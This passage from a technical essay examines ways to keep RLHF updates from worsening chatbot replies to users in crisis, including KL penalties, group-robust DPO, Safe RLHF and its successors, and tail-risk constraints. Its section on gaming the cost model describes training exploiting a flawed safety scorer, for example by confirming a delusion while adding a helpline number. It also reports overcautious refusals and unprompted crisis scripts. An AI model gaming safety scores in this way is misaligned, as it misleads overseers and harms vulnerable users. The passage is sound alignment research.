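
However, oversampling doesn't change the optimum. With β at 0.1 and a reward advantage of 0.5, the validating reply still ends up at 60%, but training now has enough examples to get there. A company that oversampled crisis conversations along with their user ratings could therefore make the model get worse faster.

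The harm might spread beyond crisis conversations. If the added users reward validation as Zhang and colleagues' simulated users did, then by their estimate, raising the share of such users by 5 points would raise endorsement of at-fault posters by about 2 points across all conversations. Oversampling therefore needs to replace user ratings on the added prompts with a different reward, such as one based on clinicians' judgements.

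Changing the reward is not straightforward either. When Zhang and colleagues tried penalising endorsement of users who had come to reflect on their behaviour, endorsement fell with one random seed and rose with another. They suggest auditing the mix of users or adding users who reward being challenged, but don't present either as a proven fix.

Including 26 crisis conversations in every batch also requires a large supply of them, because a run of 1,000 batches needs 26,000 draws. A company with 1,000 usable crisis conversations would use each one about 26 times, and the model might memorise those conversations instead of learning the behaviour.

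### Separate KL terms and penalty strengths

A company can also leave the ordinary objective alone and add a second KL term, computed on a set $C$ of crisis prompts that carry no reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big] - \beta_C\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in C}\Big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)\Big]$$

Nothing rewards change on crisis prompts, so the crisis term only has to resist changes that spread from training on other prompts. It uses forward KL, which heavily penalizes the new model for making the reference model's good replies unlikely. The term also takes little extra compute. Forward KL equals a constant minus the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ over replies from the reference model, so the company can sample those replies once, store them, and train the new model to keep them likely. Adding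 32 crisis prompts to each batch of 512 increases the number of prompts by about 6%.

Like any KL penalty, the term also resists improvements, so a better crisis response has to overcome $\beta_C$.

A fixed crisis set may also miss the behaviour that a particular update threatens. *Two to Tango* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a pool of safety prompts and safe replies. At each pass through the training data, the method picks the 10% of the pool that the current model fits badly and the new data pulls against, then adds a correction toward those replies. It also drops the training examples that conflict most with them. On models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, its average safety win rate over plain fine-tuning was at least 5.1 points higher than the strongest competing method's, with comparable usefulness.

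Those runs used supervised training on instruction data mixed with potentially unsafe examples, and the main method trains on safe replies instead of using a KL term. Chen and colleagues describe the extra computation as moderate. They also found that different data endangers different safety behaviours, so when a company updates a chat model, the set of crisis examples that worked for the last update may be the wrong one for the next.

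If crisis prompts keep their user ratings, the company can instead give them a larger β. For a reference failure rate $q$, a limit $q'$ and a largest possible reward advantage $\Delta$, the optimum respects the limit when

$$\beta_C \ge \frac{\Delta}{\log \dfrac{q'(1-q)}{q(1-q')}}$$

If the reward predicts the chance of a thumbs-up, $\Delta$ is at most 1. With $q$ at 1% and $q'$ at 2%, a $\beta_C$ of 1.42 is enough however strongly users prefer validation. This guarantee applies to the exact optimum and does not cover effects that spread from other prompts, but few of the available remedies provide any numerical guarantee.

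Goel and colleagues vary the penalty in a similar way, using a harm score that a classifier or a judge model assigns. If the score is averaged over a batch, a single crisis with a score of 1 among 511 harmless prompts raises the average to only 0.002. With limits of 0.1 and 0.9 on the penalty's weight, the weight moves from 0.100 to 0.102. The optional smoothing of the score over successive batches would dilute the crisis's effect further. To protect crisis conversations, the score has to apply to each conversation separately.

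The theoretical guarantee has the same gap. It bounds the loss from an imperfect harm score by a multiple of the score's average error. If one in 1,000 conversations is a crisis, a classifier that scores every crisis 0 when it should score 1, and is perfect elsewhere, has an average error of 0.001.

All of these remedies depend on finding the crises, and OpenAI says that signs of risk can be subtle, spread across messages or buried in ordinary conversation. False alarms are fairly harmless here. The detector from the earlier example finds 87 of 100 crises in 100,000 conversations and wrongly flags about 5,000 others. Applying a large β to everything it flags means that about 5% of ordinary conversations hardly improve, which most companies could accept.

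Missed crises do more harm. If the validating reply has an advantage of 0.5, the 87 crises under the stronger penalty would produce at most two failures, and the 13 missed ones, under the ordinary β of 0.1, would produce about eight. A total of about ten is far better than the 60 failures that would occur with no detector, but most of the ten would affect the people whose distress was hardest to recognise.

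### Group-robust preference optimisation

The remedies so far require the company to decide in advance how much weight crises get. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, let training decide. They divide the preference data into $K$ groups and minimise the DPO loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\alpha}\ \sum_{g=1}^{K} \alpha_g\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi, D_g)$$

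Here $D_g$ is the data from group $g$, and the weights $\alpha_g$ are non-negative and sum to 1. The method is called GRPO, but it is unrelated to the reinforcement learning algorithm of the same name.

Each training step draws a preference pair, increases its group's weight in proportion to the pair's loss, rescales all the group weights, and then updates the model using the group's new weight. The weight update and the model update both include a factor of $N/N_g$, the size of the whole dataset divided by the size of the group, to compensate for small groups being drawn less often.

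With 100 crisis pairs among 100,000, that factor is 1,000 for crises and about 1 for everything else. Suppose the loss was 0.69 before training and now averages 0.9 on crisis pairs and 0.4 on ordinary ones. The average over all pairs is 0.4005, well below 0.69, even though the crisis loss has risen. The group-robust loss is 0.9, and the crisis weight keeps growing until the model improves on crises or the two losses meet.

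Ramesh and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic data with two groups. It had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary DPO and than importance sampling, which weights each example by the inverse of its group's size and so resembles oversampling. The advantage over importance sampling was smaller when the groups differed only in size, and clearest when they also differed in their preferences, as people in crisis do from other users.

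They then used a squared-loss variant of DPO to train Gemma-2B, a small Google model, to predict how people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan had answered survey questions. The group-robust version had better accuracy and lower loss on the worst-served country than the standard version, and narrower gaps between countries. But the country with the most data had only 2.3 times as much as the country with the least, whereas ordinary conversations outnumber crises a thousand to one.

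The method could become unstable when ordinary pairs outnumber crisis pairs a thousand to one. With equal group weights, each crisis pair then counts as much as a thousand ordinary pairs, even if it is mislabelled. A group with inconsistent labels also keeps a high loss whatever the model outputs, so the algorithm may keep raising that group's weight without reducing its loss.

A more serious problem is that the loss measures how well the model fits each group's own preferences. If users in crisis label their own preference pairs, a man who prefers to hear that his delusion is real belongs to an underserved minority, and the algorithm will give more weight to his preference. Group-robust training protects people in crisis only if someone with better judgement has labelled their pairs.

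Ramesh and colleagues show that when the prompt identifies the group, the robust version of the penalised objective has the same optimal policy as the ordinary one. The robust version can therefore help only when data, training or model capacity is limited. Those limits are severe for crisis conversations, so it could help there, but it doesn't replace a suitable β.

Later work has extended the approach more than it has tested it on safety. *TPO* (2026) adds further levels of robustness for prompts unlike the training data. *FinRegQA-EU* (2026), on questions about European financial rules, says that Group DRO, the method this approach is based on, greatly improves accuracy on the worst group with a small loss in average accuracy. Ramesh and colleagues, however, warn that focusing on the worst group can degrade average performance. They offer a parameter that blends the two goals but leave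 its tuning to future research. If a company tuned it on average user satisfaction, crisis conversations would again get a thousandth of the weight.

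## Safety as a separate cost with a limit

KL penalties restrict how far responses move from the reference model, whether or not the responses are good. Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023) uses one learned model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. Training raises the helpfulness score while keeping the average harm score under a limit. A warm crisis reply and a curt one therefore get similar harm scores if both protect the user, even if their wording is very different.

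### Separate labels for help and harm

Annotators first marked each response as safe or unsafe. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, including self-harm. The annotators then compared responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness, but a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness.

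Annotators agreed with one another more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69% and 67% of the time) than when they gave a single overall preference (62%). Ordinary RLHF on those overall preferences made the model more helpful but improved its harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did.

The reward model learns from the helpfulness comparisons with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The cost model learns from the harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels together. For a pair in which $y_h$ is the more harmful response and $y_m$ the milder one, its loss is

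$$-\log \sigma\big(c(x,y_h) - c(x,y_m)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_h\, c(x,y_h)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_m\, c(x,y_m)\big)$$

where $s$ is +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The comparison term only ranks the two responses. The sign terms push the cost of unsafe responses above zero and the cost of safe ones below it.

Suppose annotators consider two replies to the man who believes that newsreaders are speaking to him, and label the agreeable one unsafe and the protective one safe. If the cost model scores them 1 and −1, the comparison term is 0.13 and the sign terms add 0.63, for a total loss of 0.75. If it scores them 4 and 2, the comparison term is still 0.13, but the total rises to 2.27 because the safe reply now has a positive cost. The sign terms therefore make zero the boundary between safe and unsafe replies, and a limit on cost needs a fixed point like this,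 which a reward model's scores don't have.

### The limit and its multiplier

Dai and colleagues first state the goal as a limit on every response:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x,y) \le 0 \ \text{ for every prompt and response}$$

They then limit only the average cost, $\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d$, which is easier to enforce. The algorithm samples only a few responses per prompt, which is enough to estimate an average but not to rule out a rare bad response. Lowering $d$ below zero makes harmful responses less likely, and they set it to 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two.

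Training then maximises $\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] - d)$ minus a KL penalty, where the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of harm. As the chat model changes, the algorithm adjusts this price by the rule

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda\, e^{\alpha \lambda (\bar{c} - d)}$$

where $\bar{c}$ is a moving average of recent costs and $\alpha$ is a step size. The table follows five updates with the settings of the third round, which were a limit of −3, a step size of 0.04 and a starting $\lambda$ of 1. The mean costs are invented.

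| Update | Mean cost | Amount over the limit | λ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1.41 |
| 3 | −3 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 4 | −5 | −2 | 1.26 |
| 5 | −8 | −5 | 0.98 |

While the mean cost is over the limit, $\lambda$ rises and training penalises harm more heavily. Once the mean cost drops below the limit, $\lambda$ falls and helpfulness gets more weight again. The algorithm also divides the combined objective by $1+\lambda$, so a $\lambda$ of 1 gives reward and cost equal weight, and a $\lambda$ of 1.41 gives the cost 59% of the weight.

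Because $\lambda$ appears in the exponent of its own update, it rises slowly when it is low. A mean cost of 2 raises $\lambda$ from 1 to 1.22 in a single update, but from 0.1 only to 0.102. If a long run of safe responses has lowered $\lambda$, the algorithm will react late when harmful responses return.

### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a Llama model fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions, and trained it for three rounds, producing Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. Each round used new responses from the latest model, new labels, and newly trained reward and cost models. From the second round on, the researchers also wrote prompts designed to elicit unsafe responses from the latest model.

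On the evaluation set in "Safe RLHF", human annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. They also found Beaver-v3 considerably more helpful. By the last round of training, the model was already safe enough, so that round mostly improved helpfulness.

This was an impressive result in 2023, but the starting point was very unsafe. The problem is different for a chat model that already handles 99% of crises well, because the update has to avoid making its rare failures more common. The evaluation prompts also came from harm categories, public safety datasets and the researchers' own attacks, so 2.45% isn't an estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use.

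The cost models ranked pairs correctly 74–76% of the time. Their accuracy at classifying responses as safe or unsafe fell from 96% in the first round to about 85% in the next two, perhaps because the researchers' attacks had made the examples harder. The resulting error rate of about 15% is large compared with a crisis failure rate of 1%.

The researchers also tested reward shaping, which trains on $r - \nu c$ with a fixed weight $\nu$ and no limit on the cost. They tried weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The extreme weights improved one objective at the expense of the other, and weights of 1 and 2 still gave smaller improvements than Safe RLHF, as judged by GPT-4.

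In theory, some fixed weight should match the constrained solution, because enforcing a limit is equivalent to penalising harm with the right weight. The seven weights tested may have missed it. Alternatively, adjusting the weight during training may help by penalising harm heavily early on and lightly later. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that adjusting the weight automatically is useful in practice, since nobody has to guess the right value.

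Safe RLHF handled only single-turn conversations, and Dai and colleagues leave longer ones to future work. A crisis often becomes clear only over several messages, so a cost model for crises would need the conversation so far as input. The loss could stay the same, because $x$ can be a whole conversation, but the labels and training prompts would have to change.

### Cheaper successors

Safe RLHF requires a company to train three models and run reinforcement learning with a moving price. Later methods remove parts of this procedure.

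| Method | Models to train | How it prices harm |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Reward, cost and chat models | Adjusts λ during reinforcement learning |
| Constrained DPO | Reward, cost and chat models | Adjusts λ between runs of DPO |
| One-shot dualisation | Reward, cost and chat models | Computes λ once, before training |
| Primal-dual DPO | Two chat models | Fixes λ or adjusts it |
| SafeDPO | One chat model | Reorders pairs and adds a fixed margin |
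| Fixed-penalty RLHF | Reward, cost and chat models | Applies a fixed price only above the limit |

Constrained DPO removes the reinforcement learning. In *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) score existing responses by $r - \lambda c$, generate new preference labels from those scores, and train with DPO. They then adjust $\lambda$ according to the new model's mean cost.

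In the example of the man and his newsreaders, the agreeable reply has a user-rating score of 2 and a cost of 1, while the protective reply has a score of 0 and a cost of −1. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the combined scores are 1.5 and 0.5, so 73% of the new labels go to the agreeable reply. With $\lambda$ at 2, the combined scores are 0 and 2, and that share falls to 12%.

At a $\lambda$ of 0.4, the model had a mean reward of 4.26 and a mean cost of −0.58, compared with 0.39 and −11.64 for Beaver-v1. Plain DPO had the highest reward, 6.16, but a cost of 12.45. The model isn't directly comparable with Beaver-v1, because Liu and colleagues started from the newer Llama 2. It also met the cost limit of 0 only on average. Its costs varied so widely that many individual responses must have exceeded the limit.

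One-shot dualisation, which Huang, Li and colleagues proposed in 2024, finds the price before training the chat model. The closed form for a KL-penalised policy makes this possible. For any fixed $\lambda$, the best achievable value of the objective is

$$\beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y))/\beta}\Big] + \lambda d$$

This expression depends only on the reference model, so a company can estimate it from stored responses, choose the $\lambda$ that minimises it, and train once. The estimate is imprecise when failures are rare. If the reference model fails in 1% of crises, 1,000 stored crisis responses contain only about ten failures from which to choose $\lambda$.

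Primal-dual DPO, from Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, needs no separate reward model. It first runs ordinary DPO on the helpfulness pairs to get a model $\pi_r$, whose probabilities imply a reward. It then trains on the harmlessness pairs with a loss that simplifies to

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y_m \mid x)}{\pi_r(y_m \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_h \mid x)}{\pi_r(y_h \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

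This is DPO with the less harmful response as the preferred one, the helpful model as the reference, and a strength of $\beta/\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. A larger $\lambda$, which penalises harm more heavily, therefore lets the model move further from the helpful model.

With $\lambda$ fixed at 2, 3 or 4, the method scored better than most open competitors on the Safe RLHF test prompts but worse than Beaver-v3. Adjusting $\lambda$ against a Beaver cost model took less than an hour of extra training and improved the results markedly. This supports adjusting $\lambda$ rather than fixing it, although doing so reintroduces the cost model.

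Du and colleagues prove that the amount by which the model exceeds the average limit shrinks toward zero with enough training and data, provided the data cover the relevant prompts and responses well. Coverage is likely to be worst for crisis conversations. An online version doesn't require good coverage in advance, because it encourages the model to try poorly covered responses and collects new labels on them. A company could reasonably do this with simulated users, but not with people in crisis.

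SafeDPO simplifies the process the most. It trains on ordinary preference pairs with a safety flag on each response (*Suan*, 2026). When the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, SafeDPO swaps them. For pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, it also changes the DPO loss from $-\log \sigma(m)$ to $-\log \sigma(m - \Delta)$, where $m$ is the usual DPO margin in favour of the safe response and $\Delta$ is a fixed amount. At the start of training $m$ is zero, so with $\Delta = 5$ such a pair gets almost twice the weight it would get in plain DPO. It keeps a large weight until $m$ approaches 5.

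SafeDPO needs little compute, but it gives a company no way to set a limit on the safety cost. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) show in *BSO* that the margin is equivalent to subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward of every unsafe response, so SafeDPO is another fixed-penalty method. They generalise it to a family of losses and test penalties from 5 to 50 on a model with half a billion parameters. Small penalties barely improved safety, 30 worked best, and penalties of 40 or more reduced helpfulness without making responses safer. In their main tests, scored by Beaver models, their preferred loss beat Safe RLHF and SafeDPO on both helpfulness and safety, but the larger of the two models they trained had only 3 billion parameters.

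Fixed-penalty RLHF retains the limit but stops adjusting the price. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \lambda \max\big(\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] - d,\ 0\big)$$

The penalty disappears once the mean cost meets the limit, whereas reward shaping keeps pushing the cost down. A large enough $\lambda$ guarantees that the mean cost at the optimum exceeds the limit only slightly, if at all. Suppose the reward is a predicted chance of a thumbs-up, between 0 and 1. Exceeding the limit can then raise the average reward by at most 1, so with $\lambda$ at 100 the optimum exceeds the limit by at most 0.01. Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate $\lambda$ by experiment rather than using the theoretical value.

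Human judges compared the resulting model with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts. The new model won 59% of the comparisons on harmlessness and 54% on helpfulness, counting ties as half a win. The gap was far larger on 120 jailbreak prompts, where 106 of the new model's responses were rated safe, compared with 22 of Safe RLHF's. However, the cost model that rated these responses had also guided the new model's training.

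The simpler methods give less control. A company with good crisis labels and little computing power could start with SafeDPO, but it would need a method with an explicit limit to train toward a stated failure rate. The experiments don't show which method is best for that purpose, because they mostly used small models and the same family of safety data.

### Reward from ratings, cost from wellbeing labels

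To apply the idea to user feedback, a company could keep the predicted thumbs-up as the reward and build the cost from wellbeing labels. Clinicians would mark replies to users in crisis as protective or unprotective and rank them by harm. Training would limit the mean cost over a set of crisis prompts, because crisis failures would barely change a mean over all conversations.

With the earlier scores, an unprotective crisis reply has a cost of 10 and a protective one has a cost of −1. If 1% of crisis replies are unprotective, the mean cost is $0.01 \times 10 - 0.99 \times 1$, or −0.89. A limit of −0.89 on the mean cost for crisis prompts therefore allows at most 1% of replies to be unprotective.

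In the earlier comparison of penalties and limits, doubling users' preference for the unprotective reply from 0.25 to 0.5 raised failures from 1% to 11% under a fixed penalty. Here the two costs differ by 11, so holding failures at 1% requires a $\lambda$ of 0.023 before the change and 0.045 after it. The extra failures lift the mean cost above the limit, which raises $\lambda$ toward 0.045.

The speed of this correction depends on the settings. With Safe RLHF's step size of 0.04, $\lambda$ would need more than 500 updates to double from such a low value, so a company would have to choose a much larger step size.

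A multiplier for crises also removes the need for a high $\beta$, because the cost applies only to unprotective replies. The model can still learn better answers about code or recipes, and better ways to respond to a crisis.

Safe reinforcement learning allows several costs, each with its own limit and multiplier. A company could set separate limits on failures with suicidal users and failures with delusional users, so that good performance on one couldn't compensate for the other. It could also limit how often the model uses crisis scripts in ordinary conversations. When asked for the ideal murder weapon, Beaver-v3 refused, then recommended mental health professionals and a crisis centre to someone who had shown no sign of distress.

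None of the experiments described here used a cost model for wellbeing in crises. The closest is Safe RLHF's self-harm category, which covers self-inflicted harm and content that promotes it. That category might miss a cold reply to a suicidal person, or a reply telling the man to cut off his sister. When Han and colleagues at Meta trained a model on predicted heart reactions, they included a safety reward, but with a fixed weight instead of a limit. The parts needed for a wellbeing constraint exist, but these experiments don't show how well they would work together.

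### Gaming the cost model

A cost model is learned from examples, so training can exploit its mistakes just as it can exploit a reward model's. The most dangerous mistake is to score a harmful reply as safe when users like it.

Suppose a reply confirms the man's delusion but adds a helpline number, which leads the cost model to score it −1 instead of 10. The reference model gives this reply one time in a thousand. If users prefer it by 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.1, training raises its share to 13%. This doesn't raise the measured mean cost, so it doesn't raise $\lambda$ either. An accurate multiplier can therefore suppress the openly agreeable reply while this one takes its place.

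Beaver-v1 behaved similarly. When asked for the ideal murder weapon, it refused twice, but between the refusals it suggested a small concealed knife or a semi-automatic gun. Dai and colleagues describe such partly harmful refusals as an intermediate stage in making a model both more helpful and more harmless. One would expect a useful answer between refusals if the model were exploiting its cost model, but they don't show that it was.

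A cost model can also wrongly rate a safe reply as unsafe. Pandit and colleagues argue that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts more to alarming words than to meaning. In one of their examples, it rated a reply unsafe even though the reply called social engineering "dangerous and unethical" and told the user not to try it. A good crisis reply may have to ask directly about suicide or name a dangerous medicine. A cost model with this flaw would push the chat model toward vague replies that avoid those words.

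Their tests suggest that the Safe RLHF cost model rejects most safe responses. Out of 1,000 responses from their own model, human experts confirmed at least 842 as safe, but the cost model passed only 230. On XSTest, a benchmark that mixes harmless prompts that sound dangerous with harmful ones, it rejected nearly every Safe RLHF response. This result is so extreme that a badly placed threshold could explain it as well as sensitivity to keywords could. It also conflicts with the accuracy of about 85% that Dai and colleagues measured on their own data.

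Pandit and colleagues blame the pairwise comparisons, which force the cost model to rank one safe response as more harmful than another. They argue that as responses are added, the comparisons outnumber the safety labels and can push a safe response's cost above zero. But the Safe RLHF loss includes a sign term for each response in every pair, so the influence of the labels grows with that of the comparisons. If the model could score each response independently and annotators never ranked a safe response as more harmful than an unsafe one, no safe response would end up with a positive cost. Each comparison would push the highest safe cost up with a force of at most one half, and once that cost reached zero, each sign term would push it down with a force of at least one half.

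To fix this, they drop the comparisons and train a plain classifier on safe and unsafe labels. Dai and colleagues had found that using a safety classifier's scores as the cost improved harmlessness much less than their combined loss did. The two experiments used different data and classifiers, so the choice of labelled examples may matter more than the choice of loss. For crises, those examples should include protective replies that name suicide plainly and harmful replies that end with a helpline number.

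A limit on cost reduces the incentive to exploit the cost model, compared with a reward that training always tries to raise. Once the measured cost is below the limit, $\lambda$ falls, and reducing the cost further brings less benefit. But the reward is still higher for replies that please users, including harmful ones the cost model misses.

Retraining the cost model on new mistakes is a better defence. In each round of Safe RLHF, annotators labelled responses from the latest model. From the second round on, researchers also attacked that model to find new failures. By the third round, Beaver-v3 refused the murder weapon question without naming any weapons. SafeDPO avoids the problem by training directly on labels, which leaves no learned scorer to exploit, but those labels cover only the responses in its dataset.

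A company also can't detect this kind of gaming by scoring the result with the same cost model. Du and colleagues adjusted $\lambda$ with one Beaver cost model and measured harmlessness with another, but the two may well make some of the same mistakes. A safer check is to have clinicians grade a fresh sample of crisis replies without seeing the cost model's scores, although clinicians make labelling errors too.

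## Limits on every conversation and on the worst cases

Safe RLHF limits only the average cost, so very safe replies can offset unsafe ones, a problem called safety compensation. Peng and colleagues give the example of a model that answers two prompts, one at a cost of −10 and the other at a cost of +5. The average of −2.5 meets a limit of 0 even though half of the replies are unsafe. Caution is also wasted when a needlessly guarded reply to one person offsets a harmful reply to another.

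### Counting only positive costs

Peng and colleagues call their method of penalising only positive costs Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO). Under it, the two costs count as 0 and 5, and their average of 2.5 breaks the limit. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(c(x,y),\,0)\big]$$

minus the usual KL penalty. At each step, the algorithm splits a batch of new replies by cost. Replies that cost 0 or less train the model on reward alone, and the rest train it on a mix of reward and cost, with $\lambda$ setting the share of each. The algorithm then raises $\lambda$ in proportion to the average positive cost. Since that average can't be negative, $\lambda$ never falls, although Peng and colleagues cap it (at 15 for Alpaca-7B).

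In Safe RLHF, by contrast, $\lambda$ falls whenever the average cost is below the limit. On a set of prompts for which Alpaca-7B met the average limit before training, about a third of the replies in each batch were still unsafe at the end of training with Safe RLHF, compared with only a few in each batch of 128 with RePO.

Rare failures barely move RePO's $\lambda$, however. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is a crisis, 1% of crisis replies are unprotective, and each unprotective reply has a cost of 20. The average positive cost is then 0.0002, so with a step size of 0.1, $\lambda$ grows by only 0.00002 per update. The starting value, which was 1 in these experiments, therefore has to be high enough to deter these failures. If the reward is a predicted chance of a thumbs-up, 1 is high enough, because the penalty is 20 and the reward can rise by at most 1.

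Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO, a DPO-related method that trains for helpfulness and safety in separate stages. The table shows the share of replies that each judge rated safe.

| Model | Cost model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B before safety training | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Safe RLHF | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| SACPO | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| RePO | 96.08% | 72.03% |

Much of the gap between the judges comes from differences in the prompts. The cost model scored replies to the test set of the dataset it was trained on, while GPT-4o scored replies to about 500 prompts, only 100 of which came from that test set. On those 100, GPT-4o rated 94% of RePO's replies safe, close to the cost model's figure. It rated 81% of Safe RLHF's replies safe, about ten points below the cost model's figure, so the cost model may also have overestimated their safety.

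The cost model guided the training of both models, so its scores on familiar prompts are close to a best case. RePO's worst results were on 100 prompts built around a dangerous false premise, such as one asking why you should hold soda in your mouth for an hour to remove plaque. GPT-4o rated only 49% of RePO's replies to these prompts safe, and 22% of Safe RLHF's. These prompts resemble the message from the man who thinks newsreaders are addressing him, because the user asks for nothing forbidden and a safe reply has to correct a false belief. A cost model trained mainly on harmful requests would probably be unreliable on his message too.

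RePO did better than Safe RLHF according to both judges, on every set of prompts and also when training started from Llama 3.2-3B. But the Safe RLHF model in the table is Beaver-v1, from the first of three training rounds, so the results don't show that RePO is safer than Beaver-v3.

### The mean of the worst cases

The quantity that a tail constraint limits is called conditional value at risk (CVaR). For the worst share $s$ of costs, it is

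$$\mathrm{CVaR}_s(c) = \min_t \Big\{\, t + \frac{1}{s}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(c - t,\, 0)\big] \Big\}$$

The best $t$ is the cost at which the tail begins. If 0.1% of conversations have a cost of +20 and the rest have a cost of −1, the worst 1% begins at −1, so $t = -1$ and the formula gives −1 + 100 × 0.001 × 21 = 1.1.

The table applies the same costs to 100,000 conversations that include 100 crises. Its last two columns match the earlier example, in which an update raises crisis failures from one to eleven.

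| Average taken over | All 100 crises fail | 11 fail | 1 fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | −0.98 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| The worst 5% | −0.58 | −0.95 | −1.00 |
| The worst 1% | +1.10 | −0.77 | −0.98 |
| The worst 0.1% | +20.00 | +1.31 | −0.79 |

Even a model that fails in every crisis would meet a limit of 0 on the worst 5%, and only a limit on the worst 0.1% would detect the elevenfold increase.

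If every failure has the same cost, a limit on CVaR amounts to a limit on the failure rate. CVaR is more useful when some failures are much worse than others. Suppose one update makes 10% of crisis replies cold, at a cost of 2 each, and another makes 1% of crisis replies encourage self-harm, at a cost of 20 each. All other replies have a cost of −1. The average cost is −0.70 after the first update and −0.79 after the second, so a limit on the average favours the model that encourages self-harm. RePO's penalty is the same for both, because their positive costs both average 0.2. The mean cost of the worst 1% of replies is 2 after the first update and 20 after the second, which matches most people's judgement that the second is worse.

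### Choosing the tail after training

A company might want strict protection against bad outcomes in a crisis but more freedom in a conversation about fiction. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train one model that takes the tail share $s$ as an input alongside the prompt. The algorithm draws $s$ at random, generates several replies to a prompt, and maximises the average score of the worst share $s$ of them. A small network learns to predict where that tail begins.

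The model stores several sets of changes to its parameters, and a small second network computes how to mix them for each value of $s$. Liu and colleagues found that this gave more reliable control than writing the value into the prompt. In their tests on models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, a single model performed about as well as models trained separately for each value. They also prove a bound on the loss at values of $s$ not used in training. Part of this bound shrinks in proportion to the gap between the trained values.

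A company could use a small $s$ when a detector flags a crisis and a large one elsewhere, but it would have to change how the tail is defined. Liu and colleagues define it by the reward minus a KL penalty. If the reward comes from user ratings, the lowest-scoring replies to the man and his newsreaders are the protective ones, so training with a small $s$ would treat those replies as the failures to avoid. The tail should instead be defined by a cost based on wellbeing labels.

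Liu and colleagues also average the costs of the worst replies to each prompt, then average the results over all prompts. If 10% of the replies to every crisis prompt have a cost of +20 and all other replies have a cost of −1, the worst 10% of replies to each crisis prompt average +20. But if crises make up 0.1% of prompts, the overall average is still −0.98. The objective discourages bad replies to each crisis prompt it samples, but the overall average wouldn't show whether this had worked.

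### Comparing whole cost distributions

A company can compare the new model with the reference model at every level of severity instead of choosing one tail. The new model's severity distribution is stochastically smaller than the reference model's if, for every threshold, its chance of exceeding that threshold is no higher. A model that met this standard couldn't offset extra severe failures with fewer mild ones.

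Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, base a training method on this idea and call it Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD). Let $Q(q)$ be the cost that a share $q$ of replies doesn't exceed, so that the worst 1% begins at $Q(0.99)$. RAD requires

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\, \max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_{\pi}(q),\, 0\big)\, dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

where $w$ sets how much each part of the distribution counts and $\kappa$ is the required improvement. Equal weights treat every part alike. Putting all the weight on the top tenth targets the mean of the worst 10%.

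During training, the algorithm estimates both models' cost quantiles from sampled replies. It gives each reply credit for every quantile that its cost doesn't exceed, with more credit where lowering the quantile would do more to meet the constraint. To get usable gradients, Chittepu and colleagues treat the comparison as an optimal transport problem, which means finding the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another, and smooth the solution.

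The constraint counts only improvements. Suppose the cost of ordinary replies falls from −1 to −12, while unprotective replies with a cost of +20 rise from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. Almost every quantile improves by 11, so the total is 10.99, above the $\kappa$ of 10 used in the experiments. With all the weight on the worst 10%, the total is still 10.89. The model therefore meets the constraint even though severe failures are a hundred times as common. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't certify dominance by itself, but write that the quantiles that get worse typically almost disappear as training converges.

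A company that only wants to preserve a behaviour would need the reverse constraint. It would have to add up the amounts by which quantiles got worse and keep the total near zero, with most of the weight on a very narrow tail. Setting $\kappa$ to 0 in the original constraint would achieve nothing, because every model meets that requirement.

Chittepu and colleagues used their method, RAD, to train Qwen2.5-3B with seven weightings. A cost model that had also guided training rated 97% of replies safe when the weight was on the worst 10%, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. RAD also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm from Safe RLHF, so the equal-weight version of RAD is a better baseline. That version reached 92%, which suggests that the improvement came from emphasising the tail, although the equal-weight results varied considerably between runs.

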